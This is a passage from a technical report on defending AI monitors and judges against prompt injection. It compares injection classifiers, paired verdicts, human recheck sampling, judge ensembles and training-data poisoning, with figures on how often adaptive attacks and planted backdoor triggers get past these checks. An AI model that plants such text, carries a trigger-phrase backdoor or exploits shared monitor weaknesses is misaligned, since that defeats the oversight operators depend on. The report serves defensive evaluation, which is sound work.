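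Some of the protection can be proved. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) considers an agent that loses every tool an injection could use as soon as it first reads untrusted text. Computer-checked proofs show that such an agent leaks only what it would also leak if its model ignored all planted instructions. The result assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers only one action. The agent also loses those tools for legitimate work, such as replying to the email it has just read. Most monitors could accept this because they only need to report a verdict, but a code reviewer that has to run the code could not.

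However, restricting a monitor's answers doesn't protect the verdict. If a monitor can return only "safe" or "unsafe", an attacker only needs to change one to the other. Dongol notes that an injection can still corrupt the quarantined model's answer, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that an applicant can still raise a résumé's ranking by planting text in it. They add that a very good résumé would achieve the same, but planting a line takes much less effort than gaining the experience for a very good résumé. Akdemir and Levy's models could return only labels, and planted text still raised the labels they gave.

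The operator can reduce this problem by asking the quarantined model for facts instead of a verdict. The model might report seven years of experience and quote the lines that support this. Software could check that the quotation appears in the visible text, then apply the employer's rule. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking for supporting passages so that a user can check the answers. But the employer has to decide in advance which facts to ask for, and may overlook a strength that isn't among them.

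Checks in ordinary code can be very strong when programmers can specify in advance what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter that searched the model's output for the secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks. But the filter already had a list of the secrets, and a monitor's verdicts can't be checked in the same way because there is no list of correct verdicts to compare them with.

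### Classifiers for planted text

An operator can put a separate classifier in front of the monitor to look for planted instructions. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) compared several detectors on a mixture of benchmarks. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the detectors caught between 0.9 and 12.5 percent of attacks. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a free classifier from Meta, missed more than 90 percent of attacks at their default settings. The mixture was deliberately varied, so a classifier tuned to one kind of document might do better.

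Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, 100 of which contain hidden instructions. If the classifier matched the best of those results, it would correctly flag 12 or 13 papers and wrongly flag 99. Some of the 99 might be papers about prompt injection that quote examples.

*SafeReview* (2026) tested Prompt Guard on papers with hidden instructions, and the classifier missed at least 88 percent of them. Prompt Guard reads at most 512 tokens at a time, while the papers averaged about 10,000, so the researchers had to feed it each paper in pieces. When they gave every flagged paper the lowest possible rating, the rank correlation they used to measure the reviewer's quality fell below 0.414, its value with no defence, probably because the classifier also flagged honest papers.

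Attackers who can see a classifier's output do even better. Nasr and colleagues got past three of four classifiers more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth 71 percent. They still consider classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which are probably most of the attacks an employer or journal receives.

### Comparing verdicts on original and cleaned evidence

An operator can test whether text in the evidence changes the monitor's verdict, rather than look for suspicious text. The monitor judges the evidence as submitted and again after cleaning, and the operator investigates if the verdicts differ. Gupta and colleagues made a similar comparison to measure how stated consequences affected their judges.

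Cleaning the evidence can affect the verdict because it shortens the evidence or changes its layout. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a study of detectors that examine images of web pages, avoids this by replacing the offending text with harmless text in the same place and style. If the verdict then changes, the content of the text is the likely reason. A monitor can also give different answers to the same evidence by chance, so an operator should run the monitor on the original evidence more than once.

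There is little evidence on how well this defence works against an attacker who knows about it. The closest test is of MELON, which runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the text it read. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, attacks on agents protected by MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95 percent when the attacker knew how it worked.

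Paired verdicts also take roughly twice as much computation, and the operator needs to know what to remove. An operator can easily remove white text from a PDF, but not a misleading paragraph in ordinary type. The method doesn't help when a company has shown the monitor only its best records, because there is nothing to remove.

### How many human rechecks are enough

A person can recheck a random sample of items without knowing how anyone might have manipulated them. The sample has to include items that the monitor passed, because a missed violation never raises an alarm.

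The monitor from the start of the report checks 10,000 items, 100 of which are violations. If its detection rate falls from 90 to 60 percent, missed violations rise from 10 to 40. The table shows how likely random rechecks are to reveal this drop, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes and the operator investigates whenever the reviewers find a certain number of misses.

| Items rechecked | Average misses found at 90% detection | Average misses found at 60% detection | Investigate at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing the fall |
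|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 misses | 1% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 4 misses | 1% | 58% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 8 | 5 misses | 3% | 92% |

The operator therefore needs about 2,000 rechecks to be fairly sure of noticing. At three minutes each, they would take 100 hours. The same number of rechecks would reveal a fall from 90 to 80 percent only 37 percent of the time. So many rechecks are needed because violations are rare, and most rechecks therefore confirm that an acceptable item is acceptable.

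Rechecking some items more often than others can save work. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a random sample in which each item's chance of selection is known, so that the operator can correct for unequal chances. An operator could then recheck files from new customers more often than files from old ones. Skipping items that the monitor rated as very safe would be risky, because successful manipulation produces that rating. The study also recommends a confidence sequence, a statistical method that lets the operator look at the results after every recheck without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm.

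Test items with known answers, such as canaries, take less work because the operator can reuse them. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises keeping a fixed set and rerunning it to see whether a model's answers have drifted. But *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that fixed items reveal only changes in the judge. If a new version of an AI agent produces work that misleads an unchanged judge, the judge will still answer the old items correctly, so someone also has to check current work.

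*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulated a company that uses automated evaluations to decide which changes to release. Random audits at a rate of 40 percent detected a sudden failure of the evaluations in 96 percent of runs, while a monitor that reused existing test results detected it in 1.7 percent. Few operators could recheck 40 percent of everything a monitor reads, but a company that makes a few releases a week might be able to.

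### Several monitors in place of one

If one monitor can be fooled, an operator might use several and take the majority verdict. This helps most when the monitors' errors are independent, but language models' errors are not independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

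n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people often disagreed too. But the best single model also beat the group on questions about law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where it was right 90.5 percent of the time and a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3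 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

Choosing better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or basic design. Disagreement is also an unreliable warning sign, because an error that all the judges share changes the panel's average without making them disagree (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026). None of these studies included an attacker, who would have reason to look for shared errors.

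A second monitor can help even if it uses the same model. When Guo and colleagues paid people to attack their trained model, the attacks succeeded in 11.7 percent of tasks, or about 31. When a second copy of the model checked the responses, the attacks succeeded in 7.1 percent, or about 19. The difference could be partly due to chance.

An operator could also raise an alarm whenever any monitor objects, instead of following the majority. For 98.4 percent of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, so this rule would probably catch more violations. It would also cause more false alarms, as with the seven tests of a company's fairness sample. Correlated errors would reduce both the extra false alarms and the extra violations caught.

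Checks that use different kinds of evidence should share fewer weaknesses, as with the layers of verification proposed for AI agreements. A language model, a rule that flags code that runs at installation, and a person who rechecks a random sample are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

### Protecting the training data

All these checks assume that the monitor itself is sound, but someone may have tampered with its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 250 planted documents compromised the largest model, although they made up only 0.00016 percent of its training text. Planting 100 documents had no clear effect on models of any size tested.

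A monitor's operator is more likely to adapt an existing model than to train one from scratch. The researchers therefore also adapted Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, not their share of the training data. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the problem. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour.

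Inspecting the data with another AI model may not reveal the problem either. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), researchers asked Claude Haiku to review 1 percent of the transcripts from a poisoned training run. With their best prompt, it flagged 22 transcripts, of which one was a real case. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 and was wrong every time. The planted behaviour looked like normal tool use. The researchers think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have found it.

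Provenance records show where each example came from, who labelled it and when. If an operator learns that one contributor was dishonest, it can remove everything that person supplied and retrain the monitor. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends storing a test set with its source, sampling method and a cryptographic fingerprint, and the same practice would suit training data. A fingerprint reveals any later change, but not whether the data was sound when it was recorded. Keeping these records takes staff time, and the operator may have to reject useful data of unknown origin.

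An operator can compare unchecked examples with a small set that trusted people have checked. *SCR* (2026), a method for finding poisoned images in training data, relies on such a set. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) calls protecting training without one "exceptionally difficult", although it proposes a method for doing so.

The monitor's own training set may be small enough to check by hand. Karlsen and Eilertsen used about 1,100 security alerts, which a person could review in a few days. They also trained a comparison model on only clean data. A security team with trusted examples could do the same, then look for users whose alerts the two models treat differently. This comparison might miss any poisoning that was in the original model before the team adapted it, because both models would be affected.

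### Testing against attackers who adapt

Most published defences look much weaker once the attacker knows about them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a 2025 conference paper by Zhan and colleagues, in which adapted attacks succeeded more than half of the time against each of the eight defences tested. Nasr and colleagues later tested 12 defences and got similar results. They used automated attacks and also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who between them succeeded in every scenario. On a smaller selection of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69 percent of the time and the people, as a group, 100 percent.

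A good test of this kind is expensive. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 people and offered a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and type of task. Automated scoring makes tests cheaper, but Nasr and colleagues warn that the scoring models can also be fooled, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

Developers can reply that a defence doesn't have to be perfect if it makes attacks more trouble than they are worth. Guo and colleagues' results support this.

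| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks with a successful attack | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second copy checking responses | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

People tried harder against the trained model but succeeded less often. However, when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an AI attacker against the same model, the attacker's success rate kept rising. An attacker who can practise for long enough may therefore overcome some of the protection provided by the model's training.

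Figures for a single attempt can be misleading for the same reason. A "very strong" attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99 percent of the time. Some scenarios therefore seem to be much harder to attack than others, even after repeated attempts.

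Newer models resist prompt injection considerably better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that no attack on a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. If these were independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2 percent. On a general benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent for Opus 5, compared with 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls that model its most robust to that point on an external prompt injection benchmark.

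These tests mostly measure whether an agent carries out a planted instruction. A monitor could pass them all and still accept a false comment as true, or judge more leniently when its input mentions a product launch. Its operator should also test how often an adaptive attacker can change a verdict, allowing as many attempts as attackers can make in practice.
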